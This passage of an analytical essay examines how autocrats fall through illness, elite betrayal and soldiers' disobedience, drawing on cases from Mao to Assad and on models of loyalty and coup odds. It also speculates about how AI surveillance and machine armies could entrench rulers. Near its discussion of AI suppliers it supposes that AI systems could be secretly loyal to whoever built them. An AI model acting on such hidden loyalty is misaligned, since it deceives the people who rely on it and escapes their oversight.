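A ruler's mortality can also bring him down before he dies. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, start from the idea that insiders stay loyal because they expect the ruler to go on rewarding them. Let *h* be the chance that the ruler lives through the next period, and *c* the chance that a new ruler would keep a given insider. If an established ruler keeps his supporters for as long as he lives, an insider who stays loyal has a chance of keeping his place of

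h + (1 − h)c

An insider who helps a challenger to power has only the chance *c*. The advantage of loyalty is the difference between the two chances, which simplifies to h(1 − c).

If a ruler needs ten supporters and can draw them from a hundred people, *c* is 0.1. When the ruler is healthy and has a 98 percent chance of surviving (*h* = 0.98), loyalty improves an insider's chance of keeping his place by 88 percentage points. If the ruler has cancer and an even chance of surviving, the advantage falls to 45 points, and it reaches zero when death is certain. Insiders may then back a rival or decline to defend the ruler against a crowd. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point to the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986, who were both chronically ill when their supporters let protesters win.

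To test the theory, they recorded how leaders died, including those who died within ten years of leaving office, and separated long illnesses that insiders could have noticed from sudden ones. Leaders in the last year of a chronic illness faced nearly four times a healthy leader's risk of domestic removal. Leaders close to death from other natural causes faced about 2.5 times the healthy leader's risk. Being ten years older raised the risk by only about 20%.

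The evidence is weaker for the most closed dictatorships. The estimates include democracies, and the statistical model finds no clear difference between democracies and dictatorships in how much illness multiplies the risk. A follow-up, *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022), found that illness raised the yearly chance of a coup attempt by about six percentage points where the ruler depended on a moderate share of the population, but did not raise it where he depended on very few people. Such rulers may be better at hiding an illness, or at purging people who react to it. The follow-up uses Mugabe as an example of how much health can matter. His army and party stayed loyal through economic ruin and deserted him only when he grew frail and his wife looked likely to succeed him.

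### China after Mao

Mao Zedong never solved the crown prince problem. His first presumed heir, Liu Shaoqi, died in custody in 1969 after Mao turned on him. That year the party named Marshal Lin Biao as Mao's successor in its constitution. Lin died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country after an alleged plot against Mao. In 1976 Mao settled on Hua Guofeng, who had too small a following to threaten him but was also poorly placed to hold power after Mao's death.

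Mao died on 9 September 1976. Within a month his chosen heir, Hua Guofeng, and senior military and security figures had arrested the Gang of Four, the radical leaders who were Mao's closest ideological allies and included his widow. They went to prison. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had twice purged, was the dominant leader, and in 1981 Hua lost the party chairmanship. Mao's policies were reversed, but the Communist Party kept its hold on power. Everyone in the contest wanted to lead the party rather than abolish it.

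People's lives changed enormously. The economist Bryan Caplan observes in a 2005 Econlib post that Deng let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find a milder version of this pattern in *After Putin*. Repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, most of all after long-serving personalist rulers. Some of this easing is probably a return to normal, because such rulers usually become more repressive towards the end.

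Deng's generation tried to prevent another Mao. The 1982 constitution limited the state president to two consecutive terms, and the party leadership passed peacefully from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao in 2002 and to Xi Jinping in 2012. Meng's treatment of China as a model of government by rules fits the period before Xi better than the present. China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi took a third term as party leader in 2022. He is now 73 and had named no heir by the end of 2025. The next party congress, due in 2027, would be the usual occasion to promote one. If Xi died before then, the party's organisation would favour continuity, but there would be no agreed candidate. His colleagues would have to bargain over the succession, which Deng's rules had settled for his two predecessors.

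### North Korea's family successions

Kim Il Sung, who founded the North Korean regime, chose his son Kim Jong Il as his successor and presented him to a party congress in 1980. By the time Kim Il Sung died in 1994, his son had spent years running much of the state. The second handover was much more hurried. Kim Jong Il had a stroke in 2008, introduced his son Kim Jong Un to the public in September 2010 and died in December 2011. Kim Jong Un was still in his twenties, but the regime held together. Family rule had settled which family would govern, but it left the ruler's relatives as his most dangerous rivals. In 2013 Kim Jong Un had his uncle Jang Song Thaek, one of the most powerful men in the country, executed. His exiled half-brother Kim Jong Nam died in a nerve-agent attack at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017.

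The Soviet Union softened after Stalin's death and China after Mao's, but North Korea did not soften after its founder died. In a letter in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, one reader suggests that a dictator who rises through a party destroys anyone as ruthless as himself, so only milder people are left to succeed him. A father, the reader argues, has no need to destroy his son and can bring him up to be equally brutal. Another reader doubts that heredity reliably produces brutal and capable rulers. Two successions in one country are too few to settle the matter, and North Korea's isolation could explain its harshness just as well.

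Kim Jong Un, now in his early forties, seems to be preparing a third succession unusually early. His daughter, whom foreign observers call Kim Ju Ae, first appeared in public at a missile launch in November 2022 and went with him to Beijing in September 2025. South Korea's intelligence service told lawmakers in February 2026 that she had reached the stage of being designated as heir. She is probably about 13, too young to threaten her father's rule. But if he died soon, other people would have to govern in her name, and they could become her rivals for power.

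### Whether an ageless dictator would rule for ever

Some people argue that tyranny would become permanent if medicine stopped ageing. In their view, a founder like Stalin or Mao has killed or frightened everyone who might remove him, so only his death can bring a milder successor or a power struggle that the regime might lose. Caplan, whose wider worry is a totalitarian world government, estimates an 80% chance that Stalin would still rule Russia today if he had not aged, according to 80,000 Hours.

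Stalin would have needed a yearly risk of losing power of about 0.3% to have an 80% chance of ruling from 1953 until now. In Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data, personalist rulers aged 65 or over with at least twenty years in office ruled for 36 years on average, and half of them lost power for reasons other than death. That implies, very roughly, a 3% chance each year of losing power for such reasons, well above 0.3%. At that rate, a ruler who did not age would have about a one in ten chance of lasting another 73 years. Stalin controlled his country more tightly than most of the rulers in that sample, so his chances were probably better than one in ten, but a figure as high as 80% is much harder to justify.

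Anders Sandberg, who studied long-term risks at Oxford University, disagrees with Caplan. He used databases of political leaders to estimate how much a ruler's age adds to the yearly risk of losing power, then modelled how long rulers would last without that effect. The most authoritarian leaders, who last about 12 years on average, would have lasted about four years longer. The people around most dictators get rid of them before they are old enough for ageing to matter.

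A common reply is that the average is the wrong figure to worry about. An average gain of four years could mean that every dictator gains four years, or that 96% gain nothing and 4% gain a century each. As with very durable regimes, such a minority would be hard to detect in data on ordinary dictators.

Both sides can be right, because a ruler's death matters more when fewer other dangers remain. About ten of the 79 regimes that lost a ruler to natural causes had fallen by the following year. Even if the deaths caused all ten collapses, without them the average yearly risk of collapse for autocracies since 1946 would have been 4.7% instead of 4.9%. This estimate leaves out coups against ailing rulers, but the effect would still be small if they were included.

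A regime that had eliminated every other danger and changed rulers once every 25 years would go through forty successions in 1,000 years. If each ruler's death carried the 6% risk found in well-organised dictatorships, the regime would have an 8% chance of surviving all forty. At the 22% risk found in highly personalised ones, its chance would be about 1 in 20,000. Preventing these deaths would remove the only thing likely to end such a regime. Life extension therefore adds little to the danger from a typical dictator, but a great deal when the dictator is already almost impossible to remove.

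Ageless rulers could still die by violence. The yearly chance that an assassin kills a given national leader is now below 0.3%, according to NBER. At 0.3%, only about 5% of ageless rulers would escape assassination for 1,000 years. An AI-backed tyrant with machine bodyguards might well face a lower risk.

### What AI-driven medicine would change

AI could lengthen rulers' lives well before anyone finds a way to stop ageing, by detecting illnesses earlier and speeding up the search for treatments. Treatments that only slow ageing would still postpone successions. If rulers held power for 50 years instead of 25, the well-organised regime in the example would face twenty successions in 1,000 years, and its chance of surviving them all would rise from 8% to 29%. Twenty-five more years of Stalin or Mao would have been a disaster for their subjects, even if their regimes had ended no later.

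Better medicine would also affect loyalty. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, insiders desert a ruler when his chance of survival drops, and an ageless ruler's chance would stay high. If he also controlled who received the treatment, anyone who fell out of favour would lose decades of life as well as a job. That would give insiders a powerful reason to obey, but it would also give any who expected to be purged a powerful reason to strike first.

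Heirs could become less patient if they expect the ruler to reign forever. A deputy of 50 who serves a ruler of 75 can hope to inherit by waiting. If the ruler will never grow old, a coup is the deputy's only way to take power, and his own long life gives him more to gain from it. Sandberg similarly suggests that the men around a dictator may eventually get fed up with waiting. Nobody has data on which effect would be stronger, since no insider has ever served a ruler he expected to live for centuries.

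In the nearer term, AI could help rulers hide their illnesses. Rulers already do this, but the news tends to get out through doctors, nurses and foreign hospitals. If AI systems diagnosed and treated a ruler, he would need to trust fewer people. However, rivals and foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to look for signs of disease in his voice, walk and public appearances.

None of this would help a regime choose its next leader. A ruler who expected to live indefinitely would have little reason to tolerate a strong vice-president or train an heir, and after a century of his rule, nobody alive might remember a transfer of power. If an accident or a bomb then killed him, the regime would resemble Touré's Guinea more than Nyerere's Tanzania. The exception would be if AI systems that outlived him kept enforcing his wishes, as 80,000 Hours fears.

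## Betrayal by the ruling elite

Even a healthy ruler depends on people who could turn against him. Elite defection happens when members of the ruling elite withdraw their support and either help remove the ruler or stand aside while others do it. It differs from disobedience by enforcers, because a soldier who won't fire on a crowd may have no opinion about who should govern, and from popular revolt, which begins among people outside the regime. Elites can defect without either, as in Tunisia in 1987, when the prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had doctors declare the elderly president unfit and took his place without an uprising.

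Svolik's finding that insiders carried out about two-thirds of unconstitutional removals depends on a broad definition of a coup. *How Dictatorships Work*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, uses the word only for an overthrow by the regime's own military. That definition would exclude Khrushchev's removal by his party colleagues.

### Why allies cannot rely on a ruler's promises

A ruler usually takes power with the help of allies, who expect offices, money and a say in policy in return. Once in power, he would gain by keeping more for himself. No independent authority can enforce the bargain, so his allies' only protection is the threat to remove him. Svolik calls this the problem of power-sharing.

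The threat of a coup is a weak deterrent. In the model set out in Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the ruler tries to gain power at his allies' expense, and they threaten a coup to deter him. Because the allies can't be sure that a coup would succeed, the ruler can take a little power at a time, so that no single step seems worth the risk of rebelling. Each step he gets away with makes the next rebellion less likely to succeed. In Svolik's account, most rulers who try this never gain complete power over their allies, but a few do.

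Those few become "established" autocrats, while a ruler whose allies can still credibly threaten him is "contested". Until about 1958, Mao was contested and still listened to other leaders, but he later became established and overrode them. Established autocrats rarely fall to insiders because they have already stripped of power, killed or bought off everyone who could organise a coup. This is partly circular, since a ruler whom insiders can't threaten will by definition seldom fall to them. It can also be hard to tell which kind a ruler is until someone tries to remove him. Mugabe, for example, looked established for decades before his army put him under house arrest.

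Bodies such as a politburo can make power-sharing last longer. Regular meetings with known rules let allies see whether the ruler is breaking the power-sharing agreement, and they prevent false alarms from turning into coups. Svolik finds that such institutions make ruling coalitions more stable, but only where the allies could remove the ruler if he ignored the rules. China's collective leadership bound Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led evenly balanced coalitions, but not Deng Xiaoping, whose personal following was much larger than anyone else's. Kim and Sudduth, in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, add that the effect depends on what the plotters want. A politburo gives insiders an alternative to a coup for dealing with a bad leader, but it offers little to officers who want to replace the whole regime.

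### When an ally should join a plot

An invented example shows what an ally has to weigh. Suppose he gains 5 if a plot succeeds, loses 10 if it fails and gets 1 by staying loyal. If *p* is the chance of success, he should join when

5p − 10(1 − p) > 1

which means that *p* must be above 11/15, or about 73%. If he expects the ruler to discard him, so that staying is worth 0, the threshold falls to 10/15, or about 67%.

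That is a small change, and the payoff from being discarded is often much worse than 0. An ally who expects prison or execution if he stays loyal loses 10 whether he plots and fails or does nothing, so he should join any plot that has a chance of success.

Few plots reach a 73% chance of success, because they need several people and any of them might talk. If a plot needs six people and each has a 5% chance of giving it away, its chance of staying secret is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. That is barely enough, even if every plot that stays secret succeeds. If each person's chance of giving it away rises to 10%, the plot's chance of staying secret drops to 53%. A small improvement in the surveillance of individuals can therefore make a plot much more likely to be exposed.

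### Khrushchev's removal in 1964

Khrushchev's colleagues tried to remove him twice. In June 1957 a majority of the Presidium, the party's top committee, turned against him. He insisted that only the much larger Central Committee could dismiss him, and the defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, sent military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow, where they backed Khrushchev. Khrushchev let the losers live, sending Vyacheslav Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and Georgy Malenkov to Kazakhstan to run a power station. Zhukov's help had shown how much Khrushchev depended on him, and Khrushchev dismissed him four months later.

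By 1964 Khrushchev had lost the Central Committee too. He had split the party's regional organisations into industrial and agricultural branches, which halved many local bosses' territory, and he had introduced compulsory turnover in party posts. Brezhnev and his allies spent months sounding out officials. They also won over Vladimir Semichastny, the head of the KGB, which ran the secret police and the leaders' bodyguards. In October they called Khrushchev back from a holiday on the Black Sea. The Presidium attacked his record until he gave in, and the Central Committee approved his retirement, officially because of his age and health. He lived on a state pension until he died in 1971.

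Khrushchev was a contested autocrat, and his mercy towards the plotters of 1957 may have made the second plot easier to organise. If a failed plotter is sent to Mongolia as ambassador instead of being killed, his loss might be 2 rather than 10, and the threshold in the example falls from 73% to 43%. But colleagues who didn't fear for their lives also had less need to strike first, and they waited seven years.

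Khrushchev was overthrown despite a warning. Weeks before the coup, a former bodyguard of one of the conspirators told Khrushchev's son about the plot. Khrushchev asked a colleague to look into it and then went on holiday. AI surveillance might have given him stronger evidence, but if its reports had gone to Semichastny, the KGB chairman and a member of the plot, it would have helped the conspirators.

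### What loyalty costs

A ruler can also pay his allies to stay loyal. Selectorate theory, developed by Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and two co-authors, explains how much he has to pay. It distinguishes the winning coalition, whose support the ruler needs, from the selectorate, the larger pool he could draw it from. A ruler with 100 million dollars to spend can give ten supporters 10 million each. If he needed a million supporters, he could give them only 100 dollars each and would do better to build roads they can all use. As the coalition grows, a ruler therefore has less reason to resort to corruption and more reason to spend on things that benefit everyone.

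The more people who are eligible to join the ruler's coalition, the less he has to pay his supporters to keep them loyal. Suppose he has 100 to spend each year, needs ten supporters and always keeps the ones he has. A challenger offers to divide the whole 100 among ten backers in his first year, and to pay the ruler's usual rate after that. But once the challenger is secure, he will choose his permanent supporters from everyone eligible. If a hundred people are eligible, each backer has only a 10% chance of keeping his place. Over ten years, the ruler can match the challenger's offer by paying each supporter about 1.1 a year, which leaves him 89 to spend as he likes. If only eleven people are eligible, each backer has a 91% chance of keeping his place, so the ruler must pay each supporter 5.5 a year and keeps only 45.

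Whether a replaceable official is loyal depends on who he expects to drop him. If he thinks the next ruler would have no use for him, he will cling to the present one, who can keep him loyal with small rewards. If he thinks the present ruler is about to drop him, as in the example of the plot, he has much less to lose by backing someone else. AI could create either fear. A ruler who automates administration needs fewer ministers, so those who remain have little chance of a place under a rival, but they also have reason to wonder which of them he will drop next.

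### Loyal or competent deputies

Rulers often choose mediocre deputies. *Dictators and Their Viziers*, a paper by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains why. An able deputy is better at judging whether a plot against the ruler will succeed, so he knows when he would gain from betrayal. A less able deputy is safer to employ because he can't tell. Weak rulers face more plots, so they have the most reason to prefer mediocre deputies. In a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two economists calls this a "toy model", good for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

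Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a newer model, written with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the deputy himself might seize power. In this model, an incompetent ruler may do best with no deputy, like Idi Amin of Uganda, who often served as his own defence minister. Most rulers pick someone neither too able nor too useless, as Stalin did with Molotov. A very capable ruler can risk having a very capable deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü in Turkey, but he needs luck to find one.

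AI might weaken this trade-off, because a ruler could rely on it for competence and choose ministers for loyalty alone, though he would still have to know when to trust it. The newer model also suggests that when power is worth more, a deputy has more reason to seize it, so rulers are less willing to have one. If AI made control of the state far more lucrative, rulers might therefore share less power even if they felt no weaker. But if AI advice made a ruler much more competent, he could risk appointing more capable deputies. The model is too abstract to show which effect would be larger.

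### Coup-proofing and the purge of China's generals

Rulers make coups harder to organise, a practice called coup-proofing, by rotating commanders, setting rival forces to watch one another, promoting relatives and purging officers who become too popular. But as Svolik explains, any army strong enough to crush the opposition is also strong enough to remove the ruler. Ben Ali, who had taken power from inside the regime, kept Tunisia's army small and poorly equipped. When mass protests broke out in 2010–2011, the army did not save him and he fled.

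Rulers need less coup-proofing if they overthrew a whole regime with the help of a strong and loyal coalition. Sudduth and Bell's *The Rise Predicts the Fall* finds that such leaders are protected from most threats of forced removal, which fits Levitsky and Way's evidence on revolutionary regimes. Someone who seized power with a few allies and many machines would lack such a coalition, though he would also have fewer people to fear.

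China's current purge is, among other things, coup-proofing on an enormous scale. In January 2026 Xi removed Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, and Zhang Youxia, the senior general on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The party expelled both men in September. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) lists the official charges, which include forming cliques, disloyalty and taking huge bribes for promotions. The military's newspaper said their removal had eliminated a political danger, according to The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026). By the end of October, Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, were the only members left on the commission, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*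 (2026).

Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, compiled a database of senior officers who have fallen since 2022. It lists 36 officially purged generals and lieutenant generals and another 65 who are missing or may have been purged, according to the American broadcaster KEYT. Fravel, in *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, finds that the purges have affected 52% of the 176 top posts, which comprise six on the commission below Xi, 25 at the next grade and 145 at the grade below that.

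Saunders, in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, thinks Xi moved in phases, first isolating Zhang Youxia and probably letting him believe he was helping with the purge rather than being its target. This is close to Svolik's picture of a ruler who adds to his power a little at a time. Xi removed so many commanders without a known coup attempt that he appears to be an established autocrat, and Saunders describes him as at the height of his power. But Saunders can't tell from the official charges whether Xi was mainly worried about corruption, disloyalty, disobedience or poor military performance.

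Saunders expects the purge to harm China's ability to carry out large, coordinated operations such as an invasion of Taiwan, although younger and better-educated officers may improve the force over the medium term. He warns that if Xi made purges permanent, no commander would hold a post long enough to learn it, and frightened generals might try to remove him.

Saunders doubts that closer monitoring would solve the problem, because Xi already tried it. Reforms in 2016 strengthened the political officers and discipline inspectors inside the armed forces, but these monitors probably became corrupt themselves. One of them, Admiral Miao Hua, kept the political files on senior officers and recommended them for promotion until Xi purged him in 2024. Xi doesn't have enough attention to watch everyone himself. AI could help with both problems, because it could read every general's messages and bank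 records and couldn't be bribed with a promotion. Xi would still need people he trusted to run the system and act on what it found.

### Whether AI would end elite defection

If AI monitoring halved a plot's chance of success, most allies would stay loyal. But AI could also make allies unnecessary, and the ruler may then purge them. The next table shows how high the risk of a purge must be before an ally should join a plot. It uses the payoffs from the earlier example and assumes that a purge is as bad for the ally as a failed plot.

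| Chance that the plot succeeds | Risk of a purge that makes joining worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 73% | 0% |
| 53% | 28% |
| 40% | 45% |
| 10% | 86% |

Good monitoring therefore makes a ruler much safer, but not if he purges without restraint. If a plot had a 10% chance of success, only allies who felt almost doomed would join it. In a regime that had purged half its top commanders, an ally might well put his own risk of being purged above 45%, which would make even a plot with a 40% chance of success worth joining.

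The most dangerous time for the ruler may be just before such a system is ready. Suppose a general thinks a plot would have a 70% chance of succeeding today but only 40% in two years, and that the ruler will probably purge him by then. In the original example, 70% was not enough to tempt him, but now it is, because waiting would leave him with worse odds and the same reason to plot. The ruler can't calm him by promising never to use the system against him, since nobody could enforce the promise.

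Rulers can reduce this danger by introducing AI gradually, so that allies never see a single moment when they must act. They can also treat fallen allies gently. If losing office meant a comfortable retirement worth 0 instead of a loss of 10, no ally in the example would join a plot with less than a 67% chance of success, however sure he was of dismissal. But allies must believe they will be treated this way, and a ruler with complete control can always change his mind. An AI system that he could not alter could in principle guarantee their pensions. It would be the independent authority that Svolik says dictatorships lack, but the ruler would have to give up some of his power to create it.

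So AI could greatly reduce elite defection where a ruler already dominates his allies and doesn't frighten them too much. It is less likely to protect a ruler whose allies can still challenge him, because they may stop him from acquiring the system or take control of it themselves.

### AI suppliers as a new elite

A ruler who relies on AI instead of generals still relies on whoever builds and runs it. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, political scientist Kaire (2026) suggests that China may already be producing such an elite. Xi has put one of his closest allies in charge of the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state promotes AI firms that follow his priorities while disciplining independent entrepreneurs. People who owe their success to the leader could give him another base of support, making him less dependent on established elites. Kaire says nobody knows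 yet how far this will go.

Technology suppliers sometimes refuse governments. In 2013 Russia's security service demanded data on Ukrainian protesters organising on VKontakte, the country's largest social network. Its founder, Pavel Durov, says he refused. Within months he had sold his shares, lost his job as chief executive and left Russia. The network continued under owners friendlier to the Kremlin.

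Democracies treat such suppliers less harshly, but they can replace them too. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its cloud and AI services after press reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. By then the unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, as the US Defense Department had demanded. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department quickly reached an agreement with a rival, OpenAI.

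In each case the supplier could refuse but could not stop the government from getting what it wanted elsewhere. That is much less power than a member of the ruling elite has. Public refusals probably understate suppliers' influence, though, because a supplier the ruler could not replace would be more likely to bargain in private, and the ruler would have good reason to give way.

Suppliers' power depends mostly on how many others could do their job. In the selectorate example, the ruler's supporters cost him five times as much when he could choose from only eleven people instead of a hundred. If only a handful of engineers understood the system that ran the police and the army, they would have similar bargaining power. A ruler could weaken them by using several suppliers, training replacements or having AI systems maintain one another, but the last option would make him depend on systems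 that might be secretly loyal to whoever built them.

Engineers also lack the armed force that generals command. Geddes and colleagues point out that officers can force a dictator to consult them because weapons and troops are spread among many commanders. A data-centre operator can switch off a regime's computers, but a few policemen can arrest him. The operator would be in a much stronger position if those computers also directed the police. Commanders would then lose their hold over the ruler because control over force would no longer be spread among them, but a plotter would need to capture only one system.

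The security chief is the person most likely to manage it. He would have access to the monitoring system, his own armed men and a legitimate reason to be in the control room, much as Semichastny had authority over Khrushchev's bodyguards. A ruler could divide the controls so that no single official could use them alone, but he would then need several people to cooperate, and they would have the same power-sharing problem that his generals had.

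## Dependence on people who carry out orders

A ruler who controls his ministers and generals still needs people to read the reports, guard the prisons and, if a crowd gathers, shoot. In May and June 1989, China's leaders sent at least 22 army divisions, roughly 300,000 troops by one estimate, to clear protesters from a single city. No ruler can personally know or reward that many people. Most are conscripts, sergeants and clerks who gain little from his rule, and some have relatives in the crowd.

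Repression requires so many people because threats work best when few defy them. A small force can intimidate a city's residents while most of them stay indoors. If many of them come out to protest, the regime has to hold many places at once, perhaps for weeks, while keeping the city fed.

A force large enough to do this could also remove the ruler, a problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. An invented formula shows the trade-off. Let *s* be the army's strength. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful revolt is 4/s per cent, and the yearly chance that the army removes the ruler is *s* per cent. His total risk, in per cent, is then roughly

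4/s + s

This comes to 5% when *s* is 1, 4% when it is 2, and 5% again when it is 4. The ruler does best with an army of medium strength and can never get below 4%. If his soldiers were machines that could not turn on him, only the risk of revolt would remain, which would be 1% at a strength of 4 and 0.1% at 40. Obedient machines would therefore let the ruler safely build a much stronger army, rather than just replace the soldiers he already has.

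McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that the usual account exaggerates the problem. Officers who overthrow a ruler inherit his enemies, so a serious outside threat gives them a reason to stay loyal. In the paper's model, officers become disloyal when they and the ruler judge the threat differently. This argument is more convincing for foreign wars than for popular revolts, because officers can often appease a crowd by removing the ruler.

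### Four kinds of disobedience

Refusal means openly saying no or walking away, and taking the consequences. Shirking means appearing to comply while doing as little as possible. In June 1989 Xu Feng, who commanded one of the divisions sent to Beijing, kept his troops in the quieter eastern suburbs and stopped answering his radio, pretending it was broken. Leaking means passing information to the public or the regime's opponents. In a mutiny, armed enforcers turn on their commanders or the regime.

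Better monitoring does most to prevent shirking and leaking, because both depend on concealment. It does less to prevent open refusal, as when a general tells his superiors that he won't carry out an order. Mutiny requires enough people to act together. Monitoring can stop them from agreeing in advance, but sometimes a public event lets them act together without an agreement.

### Romania in December 1989

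Within a week, the Romanian army avoided acting against protesters, then obeyed orders to do so, then changed sides. On 16 December, party leaders in the city of Timișoara telephoned the defence minister, Vasile Milea, and asked for troops to use against protesters. According to Google Arts & Culture's *Timișoara, the first free city*, Milea first replied that it was not a military matter, then sent five patrols without ammunition and later another ten. Ceaușescu was furious that his ministers had been so mild. On the evening of 17 December, soldiers fired on the crowds.

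The protests spread anyway. On 21 December Ceaușescu addressed a mass rally in Bucharest, and the whole country saw or heard the crowd interrupt him. *The Romanian Revolution of December 1989* describes how he hurriedly promised higher wages and pensions, then left the balcony without waiting for the usual ovation. Security forces shot protesters in the capital that night. EBSCO's *Ceauşescu Is Overthrown in Romania* reports that Milea refused an order to resume firing and that Ceaușescu apparently had him executed the next morning. The government said Milea had shot himself, and a later Romanian investigation reached the same conclusion. But few people believed the government at the time, and Ceaușescu lost whatever support he still had in the army.

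Ceaușescu's next defence minister, Victor Stănculescu, sent the troops back to barracks and urged him to leave by helicopter. The pilot also disobeyed. He said they were in danger of being shot down and landed near a town where local people soon captured Ceaușescu.

Hall (2009), in *Rewriting the Revolution*, finds that the Securitate, the secret police, obeyed Ceaușescu ruthlessly until 22 December, while the army increasingly tried to limit its part in the repression. The regime therefore fell even though some of its enforcers stayed loyal. The generals had helped to carry out the repression while it seemed likely to work, so they should not be seen mainly as men of conscience. About 160 people died before Ceaușescu fled, and in 2008 a Romanian court convicted Stănculescu and another general over the shootings of protesters.

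### Xu Qinxian's refusal

On 18 May 1989, superiors in Beijing ordered Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, to send 15,000 troops, with weapons, ammunition and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, to impose martial law in the capital by 20 May. He refused to lead them. A military court tried him on 17 March 1990, according to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025). *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (Human Rights in China, 2025) reports that the six-hour film of the trial remained secret until somebody put it online on 25 November 2025.

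Older accounts suggested that Xu objected because he had no written order, or because the party's general secretary had not approved martial law. The transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives different reasons. Xu told the court he had considered the protests a political movement that needed a political solution. If the state had to use force, he thought the police should be enough, and the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He had asked what the order meant by "other weapons", and a superior had told him it meant heavy machine guns. He said that battle lines are clear in a war, but here soldiers would be mixed with ordinary people. He admitted warning that a commander who carried out the order might become "a sinner of history".

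Under pressure from his superiors, Xu telephoned the order to his army's political commissar. He added that he would not command the operation himself, but he did not try to stop anyone else. His lawyer called this "passive non-execution," as opposed to obstructing the troops or inciting a rebellion. Xu was defending himself before a military court, so he had good reason to make his refusal sound mild. But prosecution witnesses also confirmed that he had passed the order on.

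Xu spent five years in prison. Another officer took over the 38th Group Army, and on the night of 3 June its soldiers were among those who shot at crowds in Beijing.

Ordinary soldiers caused the leadership more trouble than Xu did. When troops first tried to enter the city in May, residents surrounded their trucks, argued with the soldiers and gave them food and water. Discipline weakened, and the columns had to withdraw. One unit then spent ten days in intensive political instruction before returning.

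The leadership could survive one general's refusal because it had many other divisions. If each of 22 divisions had a one-in-five chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that more than half would refuse would be about 1 in 3,000. Refusals endanger a regime when divisions react to the same event or to one another. In Romania the whole army learned of Milea's death within hours. In China the leadership kept Xu's trial secret, although rumours of his refusal spread at once and protesters' leaflets called him a hero.

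### The Syrian army, before and after

Syria's army fired on protesters in 2011, and Bashar al-Assad stayed in power for another 13 years. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, but few entire units did. Assad relied on the units he trusted most, such as the 4th Division, where his brother Maher was a leading commander. Many of their officers belonged to the Alawite minority, like the Assads, and feared what would happen to them if the regime fell.

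In late 2024 much of the same army stopped fighting. Rebels attacked from the north-west on 27 November and took Aleppo within days. On 4 December Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers, whose wages had become almost worthless. On 7 December, according to Reuters, he told about 30 military and security chiefs that Russian help was coming and urged the ground forces to hold out. Soldiers left their posts, threw away their uniforms and went home, or crossed into Iraq. Assad fled to Moscow on 8 December.

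Most of the soldiers who stopped fighting for Assad in 2024 deserted, and few openly mutinied. Some were following orders when they left, because their commanders had called a retreat or told them to go. Assad's foreign backers were also weaker or busy elsewhere, so the soldiers could see that the regime was probably losing. They had less reason to obey than in 2011, although their orders were much the same.

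Other regimes have survived because their security forces kept shooting protesters. In Burma in 1988 the dictator Ne Win resigned during a mass uprising, but soldiers killed perhaps 3,000 people and the army continued to rule for more than two decades. Iranian security forces killed hundreds of protesters in November 2019 (about 1,500, according to Reuters), and the protests ended within days.

### How much defections matter

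The best-known data on civil resistance come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which covers major violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, about twice as often as violent ones. When members of the security forces defected, nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed.

That number makes sense as a ratio of odds. It can't mean 46 times the probability, because a campaign with a 2.2% chance of success without defections would then have more than a 100% chance with them. If a campaign has a one-in-four chance of success without defections, its odds are 1 to 3. Multiplying them by 46 gives odds of 46 to 3, or a 94% chance.

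This effect is still enormous, though probably exaggerated. Soldiers are more willing to desert a ruler who is already losing, as in Syria, so defections are a result of a campaign's success as well as a cause of it. *Going, going, gone?*, by Gleditsch, Olar and Radean, describes a similar difficulty in Algeria in 2019, where the army pushed out President Abdelaziz Bouteflika after weeks of mass protest but probably would not have acted without the protests. The paper avoids the problem by measuring only whether leaders leave office, and finds that large nonviolent campaigns threaten leaders more than violent ones do.

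Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. By Erica Chenoweth's later count, about 65% of those seeking to overthrow a regime or win independence succeeded in the 1990s, compared with fewer than 34% after 2010. Waging Nonviolence (2017) reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 had faced some lethal violence, up from 80% in 1900–2006. Chenoweth suspects that success rates fell because rulers have learned to keep insiders loyal, divide opposition movements and make a better public case for themselves. These methods don't require AI, so a further fall in success rates would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

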